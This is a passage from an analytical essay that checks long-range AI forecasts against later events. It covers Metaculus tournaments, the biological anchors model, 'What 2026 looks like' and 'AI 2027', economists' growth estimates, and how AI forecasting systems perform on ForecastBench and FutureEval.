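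Asking several questions helps because imperfect measures are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Metaculus has a set about the world five years after AGI. In the second half of 2026, the medians included 7.4% annual growth in the world economy, 40% of Americans in work and a 1% chance of human extinction. A planner can learn more about what users expect from these forecasts than from a date, since an AI that leaves 60% of Americans without a job can clearly do more than pass exams. But only 28 people had answered the question about employment and 35 the one about growth, compared with 1,900 for the date of the strong question. The extinction forecast also has a scoring problem, because no forecaster would be alive to receive points if extinction happened.

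The difficulty of defining AGI also affects the "after AGI" questions, because the five years can't begin until somebody decides that AGI has arrived. Questions about growth or employment in a named year avoid this problem. If users forecast AGI in 2030 but ordinary growth in 2035, they either doubt that this kind of AGI will change much or haven't compared their answers.

### Forecasts up to a hundred years ahead

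In October 2022 Metaculus launched a long-range forecasting tournament with Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes 30 measures, from carbon emissions and nuclear warheads to the computing power used to train AI. Participants forecast each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Because the same people answered the same question for all five years, the tournament could eventually show how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead.

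An average of 19 people answered each public question, and a separate group of about 20 professionals, from the top 2% of the site's forecasters, answered 20 of the 30. Most of the prize money was for the short horizons, with $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year questions and $8,000 for accuracy on the three-year ones, or about $270 a question. For the three longer horizons, the organisers offered $4,000 for good analysis instead of accuracy, according to *Metaculus Launches the 'Forecasting Our World In Data' Project* (christian and EdMathieu, 2022).

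In its report, Metaculus accepts that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon grows, but says that a lack of data, or of confidence in the data, should not stop people from making long-term forecasts. The participants expected a world population of 8 or 9 billion in 2122, with some chance of 20 billion. They also expected most economies to be as advanced as Scandinavia's are today and most goods to cost almost nothing.

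Some of the three-year forecasts can now be checked. The professionals expected 4,300 objects to be launched into space in 2025, and the count was 4,510. They did much worse on AI. Their median for the largest training run by 2025 was 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the public group's was 6.6 × 10²⁵, but the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶. Both groups also expected the fastest ranked supercomputer to be more than twice as fast as it was. The ranking leaves out many of the machines that companies use to train AI, which may explain both this overestimate and Prieto's earlier finding that forecasters overestimated computing power.

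The longer questions also depend on institutions that may not last. The official series on the cost of sequencing a human genome has no figures after 2022, so it can't be used to resolve even the one-year question. The tournament's funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed with its parent company the month after the launch, though Metaculus promised to pay the prizes. Scoring a question about 2122 requires institutions to measure the same thing for a century and preserve the forecasts.

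Critics of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have said that its long-range answers are more like opinion polls than forecasts. That description fits the 2052 and 2122 answers here even better, because participants could earn nothing for being right. A poll of thoughtful people can still be informative, mainly because of the reasons they give. For example, the forecasters who raised the possibility of 20 billion people expected technology and economic growth to remove today's limits on population, and readers can examine that assumption now instead of waiting until 2122.

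## Scenarios and economic forecasts compared with later events

When a survey or platform median turns out wrong, it is hard to find out why, because it combines many people's unstated reasons. A model or a written scenario is easier to check because it contains specific assumptions and events, and readers can later see which ones failed.

### The biological anchors model

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s came from a model that Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020. (Luu's complaint about guesswork over computer prices was aimed at this model.) It estimates when a company could first afford to train transformative AI, in four steps:

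1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020's methods. Cotra used several comparisons with biology as "anchors", from the computing done by one human brain to that done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, and took a weighted average.
2. Project how much companies will spend on training.
3. Project how much computation a dollar will buy.
4. Project how quickly better algorithms will make each unit of computation go further.

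Steps two to four together give the growth of "effective" computation, and transformative AI becomes affordable when the amount of effective computation reaches the requirement from step one. Cotra's median date was about 2053.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to the fourth step. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%, or threefold. Some smaller errors went in the same direction, so effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected.

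Alexander describes the model as requiring an increase of about twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting the algorithm figure alone moves the date in this simple calculation from 2042 to 2033. Cotra's own date was later because she expected growth in spending to slow. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up research, gave 2043, but it gives 2030 with the measured growth rates.

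The 30% came mostly from one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered that figure because researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for general ability. Later work found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

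Critics were right that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses, although Cotra's estimates of hardware prices, the input Luu attacked, proved fairly accurate. Cotra also used single values for growth rates that she knew were uncertain, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

AGI has not arrived, so Alexander can check the model's inputs but not its predicted arrival date. He counts it in the model's favour that the corrected version "matches the current vibes", but this is weak evidence because current opinion draws on the same trends. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the corrected model supports that scenario's case for early AGI.

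### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a story of the next five years. He imagined 2022, then imagined 2023 as if his version of 2022 had happened, and so on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly and challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines their verdicts with other checks.

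| Claim in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chatbots lead to models that write notes to themselves before answering, then to teams of AI agents | Happened in that order, at about the right times |
| By 2023, training runs cost over $100 million and revenue repays them within about a year | Happened |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Close: xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
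| AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and games become the main training for agents | Meta's Cicero played well in 2022 against people who didn't know it was an AI; companies trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research |
| AI assistants do serious economic work by 2026 | Happened |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| The US and China fight over chips by 2024 | Happened two years earlier |
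| AI has not sped up world economic growth by 2026 | Right so far |
| AI propaganda transforms politics | Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this" |
| The internet splits into separately censored territories, one of them run by a Christian coalition | Did not happen |
| Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election (mentioned in passing) | She lost |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022–2024 on the scale Arb had used for the science-fiction writers. Its yearly counts add up to 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Leaving out the middle category, as Karnofsky did, gives 73% right, compared with 44% for Asimov. But Asimov was predicting at least 30 years ahead, and Kokotajlo only one to three. Kokotajlo's accuracy also fell for later years, from seven of nine claims right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The scoring took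 about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society. The 2025 evaluation notes this, and Nardo (2026) argues it at more length in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Nardo thinks forecasters did well on capabilities because they took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the lines implied strange conclusions. No such chart exists for how Democrats will come to see AI risk or whether the US and China will negotiate.

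Kokotajlo's account of his propaganda forecast shows how extrapolating a political trend can fail. In 2021, technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, so he extended that trend and added a conservative backlash. Then such moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. The trend towards larger training runs did not reverse in this way.

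But this division has exceptions. Kokotajlo's technical claim about Diplomacy was mostly wrong, and he correctly predicted the political dispute over chips, except for its date. He also credits himself with predicting no self-driving cars, though Waymo was already running driverless taxis in several American cities when he made that assessment. Some of his social forecasts are hard to grade as well as probably wrong. He is still unsure how much AI propaganda there is, for example, because the people running it don't publish their results.

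### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and research during 2027 and ends the year with superintelligence. The title misled many readers, because its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the story roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The authors thought progress would probably be somewhat slower than in the story, so such a slowdown would match their expectations.

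| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Top company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | About $38 billion | About $67 billion |
| OpenBrain's lead over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top US companies |
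| China centralises its AI laboratories, mid-2026 | Yes | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete |

The forecast in the first row was far too high. The best score when the scenario was written was 72%, so it predicted a gain of 13 points within months, but the actual gain was 2.5. The revenue forecast was too low. The $38 billion figure is interpolated, assuming steady growth from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to the $55 billion that the scenario gives for 2026. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $67 billion a year.

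Assessments of revenue forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, a scorecard titled *Situational Awareness*, after the 2024 essay it grades, rated the essay's sketch of about $100 billion in AI revenue as far ahead of actual revenue. By late August, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

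*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averages categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but nearly half of them were about computing power. The project preferred the lowest of the three figures. By August 2026 it put the pace at 70–90%, but it had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the missed coding score, so the rise doesn't show how much progress had sped up.

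The choice of figure changes the date substantially. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would arrive in early 2028, and at 90%, around May 2027.

People close to the project did most of this grading. Kokotajlo assessed his own essay, and the person who scored the 35 claims changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. An early check by a reader, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the scenario's mid-2025 predictions running only a month late. Because the scenario was four months old in August 2025, that delay meant a pace about 20% slower than predicted. Another reader's *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* followed 53 predictions and found that the predicted risks were arriving before the predicted capabilities.

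FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) draws similar parallels. In the scenario, a model trained to code also becomes a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that had emerged the same way. FutureSearch also sees a match between the scenario's "AI safety sympathizers", who are pushed out of the leading laboratory in 2027, and Anthropic, which the Pentagon declared a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused certain uses of its models. But those two events are quite different, and readers who accept such loose matches can find support for almost any story. FutureSearch helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, though as its most cautious contributor, and admits that it can't measure how many details were right. It moved its own date for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032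 to 2031.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it as likely as not that AI would have automated programming at a leading company.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | After 2027 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About a year and a half earlier than in January |
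| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

They pushed their forecasts back during 2025 because they had improved their models and progress had been slightly slower than they expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reversed most of that shift. METR's time horizon was by then doubling every four months, not every 5.5 as they had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would need to be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found encouraging. However, he had chosen the inputs himself, and the update acknowledges that its authors' existing views might have influenced such choices.

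On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

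The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* ("Former OpenAI researcher revises his view: a super AI researcher may come next year"), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), gives the details. Anthropic's score on a combined index of tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was now responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

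Lifland and colleagues started from a 1.9-fold overall speed-up and attributed 80% of the increase to AI, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7-fold. They calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. But if the true overall speed-up is 1.3-fold, which METR considers possible, and AI caused half of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only 1.15-fold.

### Learning or noise

The passage of time alone can't explain the changes. Nine uneventful months would normally make a median at most nine months later, but Lifland's became about two years later and then moved earlier again, so he was reacting to evidence or changing his method. He and Kokotajlo gave specific reasons and published changes in both directions, as people who are learning should.

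Still, under their method, small changes in the evidence produce large changes in the date. Going from a five-hour METR time horizon to a working year takes 8.6 doublings, which is 47 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 34 months at four. Revising the doubling time this way therefore moves the date by more than a year, close to the whole shift in April. METR's estimate of the doubling time varies with the tasks and models included, so the date would swing by about a year even if the true pace never changed.

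The later forecasts are also not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The first row of the table refers to a "superhuman coder", which is a slightly more demanding standard than the "automated coder" in the later rows, and the November announcement concerns researchers. Since August, the dates have also assumed that progress is as fast as technology allows. Before that, the authors hadn't agreed on whether to account for government intervention.

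In August, the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%. Even a good model will miss by this much in about one in 25 forecasts, but the forecasters suspect that theirs was wrong and have not settled on why. One of their new dates, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping the old model and discarding every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. If the model left out the true cause of the speed-up, the remaining futures match that estimate for the wrong reasons.

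Lifland's and Kokotajlo's ranges gave readers much less reason to change their beliefs than their medians did. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that automated coding would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All of his and Kokotajlo's medians since 2025 fall between those dates.

### Why economists' estimates differ so much

Kokotajlo correctly forecast that AI would not boost world growth by 2026, but that forecast covered only the first few years. Economists' ten-year estimates vary enormously. Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to output over a decade is among the lowest. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise annual American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years after firms widely adopt it, which compounds to about 16%.

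Acemoglu differs from Briggs and Kodnani mostly in how much work he expects AI to take over. He multiplies the share of work that AI takes over, 4.6%, by the saving on that work. Briggs and Kodnani thought AI could eventually do about a quarter of current work, and using that share in his formula would raise his answer to about 3.8%. The rest of their estimate comes from larger gains per worker and from displaced people finding other jobs. In *AI and Growth*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) applied other published values to the same formula and got a roughly eighteenfold range, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68.

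A simple calculation shows how forecasts go from modest to extraordinary as the share of work done by AI rises. It assumes that AI does its share at almost no cost, that everyone it displaces moves to the remaining work, and that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions.

| Share of work AI does | Total output | Extra growth per year, spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% higher | 0.5% |
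| 25% | 33% higher | 2.9% |
| 50% | Doubled | 7.2% |
| 90% | Ten times higher | 26% |

If machines can do everything, including building more machines, human labor no longer limits growth. An automated economy that could copy itself in two years would grow by 41% a year. Kokotajlo thinks economists who rule out growth above 10% are relying on prejudice. He points out that growth rates have risen greatly over history and that rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks. Collier replies that at almost any time in human history, people would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution.

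People who forecast explosive growth assume an AI that doesn't exist yet. The low estimates are better grounded in evidence, but Erdil's objection to holding AI's abilities fixed at their 2024 level has already proved right.

### What the data showed by 2026

AI should show its economic value first in programming, and even there the measurements conflict. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In its 2026 follow-up, they worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR thinks this estimate is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their own coding about four times as fast on average. Better models and more practised users may explain some of the gap, but the first trial is a reason to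 be careful with self-reported productivity.

Evidence about jobs is also mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours across 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Both could be right if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. But technology companies also cut hiring after interest rates rose in 2022, and that is hard to separate from AI's effect.

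AI has affected American growth figures mainly through spending on building it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This investment is weak evidence of whether using AI makes firms more productive. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is a better sign of use, but at $105 billion it is only about 0.1% of world output. The net gain from using AI could be larger or smaller than that revenue, since a firm that pays $1 to save $1.10 gains ten cents.

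These results don't settle the dispute among economists. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds less than 0.1% a year, which is smaller than the usual revisions to GDP figures. Briggs and Kodnani's ten-year forecast period begins only after widespread adoption. The absence of a visible boom so far is evidence only against forecasts of very fast growth by 2026, which even *AI 2027* didn't predict.

### Institutions or automated research

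In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they want governments to put more effort into reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

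Lifland and colleagues make the opposing case, starting with change inside a single company. An AI developer can adopt its own tools as soon as they work, without a regulator's permission, and can test many of its ideas by running code, so it faces few of the obstacles that slow AI in a hospital or a court. If Anthropic's recent pace continues without speeding up further, Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers by about the end of 2027. Extending the company's chart of how much of its research AI handles gives late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three calculations rely on one company and on trends that are only a year or two old.

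The two sides disagree most directly about research taste, Lifland and colleagues' term for the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. This work is open-ended, so if the chasm is real, AI's taste should improve much more slowly than its coding. Lifland and colleagues expect taste to rise steadily, and in the typical future that passes their filter, AI's taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. METR's task of designing new AI evaluations gives each side some support. The staff found none of the results useful, but the best model's grade rose within a year.

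Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a forecast of what AI could do, while economists' estimates depend on what firms use it for, so even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not prove that institutions don't matter. If such an AI existed in 2028 and the world economy were still growing by about 3% a year in the early 2030s, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would have been right that institutions set the pace of change. Growth of 15% a year would be strong evidence that capable enough AI can get around slow institutions.

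## AI systems as forecasters

Programs built on language models now answer forecasting questions in minutes. The best of them do about as well as skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. Evidence on how well they forecast AI itself is much scarcer and not encouraging.

### How an automated forecaster works

Developers start with a general-purpose language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and add a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a research procedure. Cassi AI's system, among the most accurate, splits each question into smaller ones, runs searches and discards stale or irrelevant results. Several models then forecast separately, and another compares their reasoning and gives the final probability. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to answer Alexander's question about halving the rate of colds, and it cited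 212 sources.

Metaculus also runs simpler bots, most of which use a single model with a news search. It instructs them to write down how much time is left until the outcome is known, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each outcome could happen before they give a number. The instructions also include the statement that "the world changes slowly most of the time", which may be poor advice for questions about AI.

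In a review of its own research up to May 2026, Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its fall 2025 tournament, winning bots used a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others, and 86% of the winners combined several forecasts. Some developers also correct the final probability with the formula

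log odds of corrected forecast = a + b × log odds of original forecast,

choosing a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. If a is 0 and b is 0.8, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 85%. This kind of correction improved the Brier score of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

AI forecasting has improved quickly. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which single models without a search tool did little better than chance. It also describes a 2025 test on 300 Kalshi questions, in which leading models were overconfident and most did worse than the base rate.

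### How answers leak into tests on past questions

The quickest way to test a forecaster is a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved and tries to limit the model to what people knew beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a model can still get information about the answers, for example through search engines. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 still prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine ranks old pages by their current relevance. Models also sometimes have information about events after their official training cutoff.

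The choice of question can give away the answer too. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died, which makes the answer no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

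Several early claims that AI matched superforecasters came from backtests. One system scored 0.108 on old questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters, but its developers acknowledged that some answers might have leaked. A backtest of ten-year forecasts would be harder to run, because it would need a model that had no information from after 2016 but could reason as well as today's models.

### ForecastBench

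*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that avoids this problem by asking only about future events, so nobody knows the answers when the models forecast. Each round now has 500 questions, half generated from data such as share prices and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi, was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on the market questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, later gave the overall scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Each score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a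 Brier score adjusted for difficulty, so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score came from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The AI systems answered different, later questions, and the institute says that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Developers can also keep entering new systems, and one superforecaster noted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that with enough attempts a system will eventually beat the human score by chance.

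Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices, because the test shows forecasters the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that submitting the price shown would score 70.9 on the market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) came closest to clearly beating it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and copying alone can't explain Cassi's score.

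Market prices matter a great deal to weaker systems. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. Those models had no news search, so the lower score understates what a full system can do without a price. Still, it is a reason for caution about AI forecasts on ten-year AI questions, where a good market price rarely exists.

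### FutureEval

Metaculus's FutureEval compares bots with people who answer the same questions in the same season, so it has no fixed human score. Ten professional forecasters answer about a third of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared questions.

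On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. For example, the bots would score −20 if they gave 57% to what happened and the professionals gave it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
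| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the last gap, and the interval in the table is calculated from that figure. If the teams were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the teams are equal. The true gap could be six points in favor of either the professionals or the bots. Narrowing the interval to two points either side would take about ten times as many questions.

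The distinction matters because the 8.9-point gap in late 2024 was also not statistically significant, yet the professionals won clearly in the next two seasons. In spring 2026, they outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, a split that a fair coin would produce less than 1% of the time. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

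Even so, the bots have clearly improved, since the summer interval lies entirely above the one for the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment pointed out in July that Metaculus's professionals led the bots "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reported a spring result that removed most of the support for that claim.

Some human forecasters have also changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to matching the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but he gives the specific reason that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, such as reading election results in Amharic.

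### Forecasting AI itself

That advantage may be worth much less on a ten-year question, because no document contains the answer and there may be no suitable base rate. Developers also have no resolved ten-year AI forecasts for correcting a model's probabilities. A correction fitted to questions that resolve in three months could make the longer forecasts worse.

AI forecasters have already made at least one bad mistake about AI. Alexander reports that in mid-2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September, and Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November.

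Some of the experts Alexander consulted see no special problem with forecasting AI, since even good forecasters sometimes miss. One event can't prove the forecasters wrong, but it is some evidence against their forecast. If the true probability of a solution was 25%, it was five times what they estimated.

A better test is whether the errors keep going in the same direction. One surprise can make many forecasts too low at once, as happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But after that surprise, a good forecaster's next forecast should be about as likely to be too high as too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH test by June 2022. The actual score was far higher, and their forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were again too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2025 forecasts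 for FrontierMath were also too low, as was the later Millennium forecast. If each of these four rounds had been equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all four being too low would have been about 6%.

That is suggestive, but writers who argue that forecasters underestimate AI tend to pick cases where that happened. The AI Digest forecasts for 2025 were close on several tests and too high on one, and Prieto found no overall bias in the Metaculus tournament. The "no special problem" view therefore looks weak for mathematics and test scores, but could be right about AI more broadly. AI systems' own forecasting record is too short to settle the question.

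People may also have underestimated AI forecasting. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had used a straight-line extrapolation to project parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI reached approximate parity four months before the projected date. Parity is an easier standard than a clear win, so the panel's dates could still be right, but 2030 and 2033 now look late.

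AI systems are also weak at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Planners need these questions to compare policies. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the experts he consulted thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement. The institute is now also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed, to compare the outcomes.

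### What cheap forecasts change

Hiring a team of superforecasters for one question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At FutureSearch's $8 a forecast, a planner could ask about all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions for about $8,200. Organisations can also publish AI forecasts alongside human ones. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, did this in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

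Asking many related questions makes it easy to check whether the answers are consistent. A program could immediately catch a mistake like the one superforecasters made in 2022, when they gave explosive economic growth a higher chance of happening by 2070 than by 2100. It could also ask the same question in several wordings, or check a forecast against the conditional forecasts it is built from. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Changing the two growth forecasts to 3% by 2070 and 3.8% by 2100 would remove the contradiction, but both could still be far too low.

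Lowering the cost of forecasts doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether they were right. A company that makes a million forecasts about 2036 today must still wait ten years to score them. Until then, the main evidence of its skill is its short-range record, as it is for a superforecaster.

Averaging AI forecasts, like averaging people's, does not remove the errors they share. If each forecast has a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of n forecasts has a typical error of

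s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If a single forecast's typical error (s) is 20 percentage points and the correlation between forecasts' errors (ρ) is 0.6, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error only to 16 points, and averaging a thousand would still leave it above 15. FutureEval's results also show the limits of adding bots. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the top ten, though the main cause there may be that the extra bots were less accurate.

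Nobody has measured this correlation for ten-year AI forecasts, but it is probably high, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including human forecasts about AI. Alexander asked two systems how likely it was that the US and China would agree a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander's movement is working for such a treaty, and he has not given up on it. He decided that the question was probably outside what these systems do well. He may be right, but anyone could use the same reason to dismiss a long-range AI forecast they dislike.

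*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked several AI models to predict AI test scores for 2026 and 2027. All of them predicted further gains, but the size of those gains varied substantially, with DeepSeek's R1 consistently among the more cautious. The forecasts differed most on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which models still had plenty of room to improve.

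## How long-range AI forecasts are used and misread

Forecasts about AI have probably had the most influence on people who already liked forecasting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to persuade effective altruists and rationalists, a mostly online community that tries to improve human reasoning. These groups are also the most involved in AI safety, so a Metaculus forecast can affect careers, research and grants even if no government acts on it.

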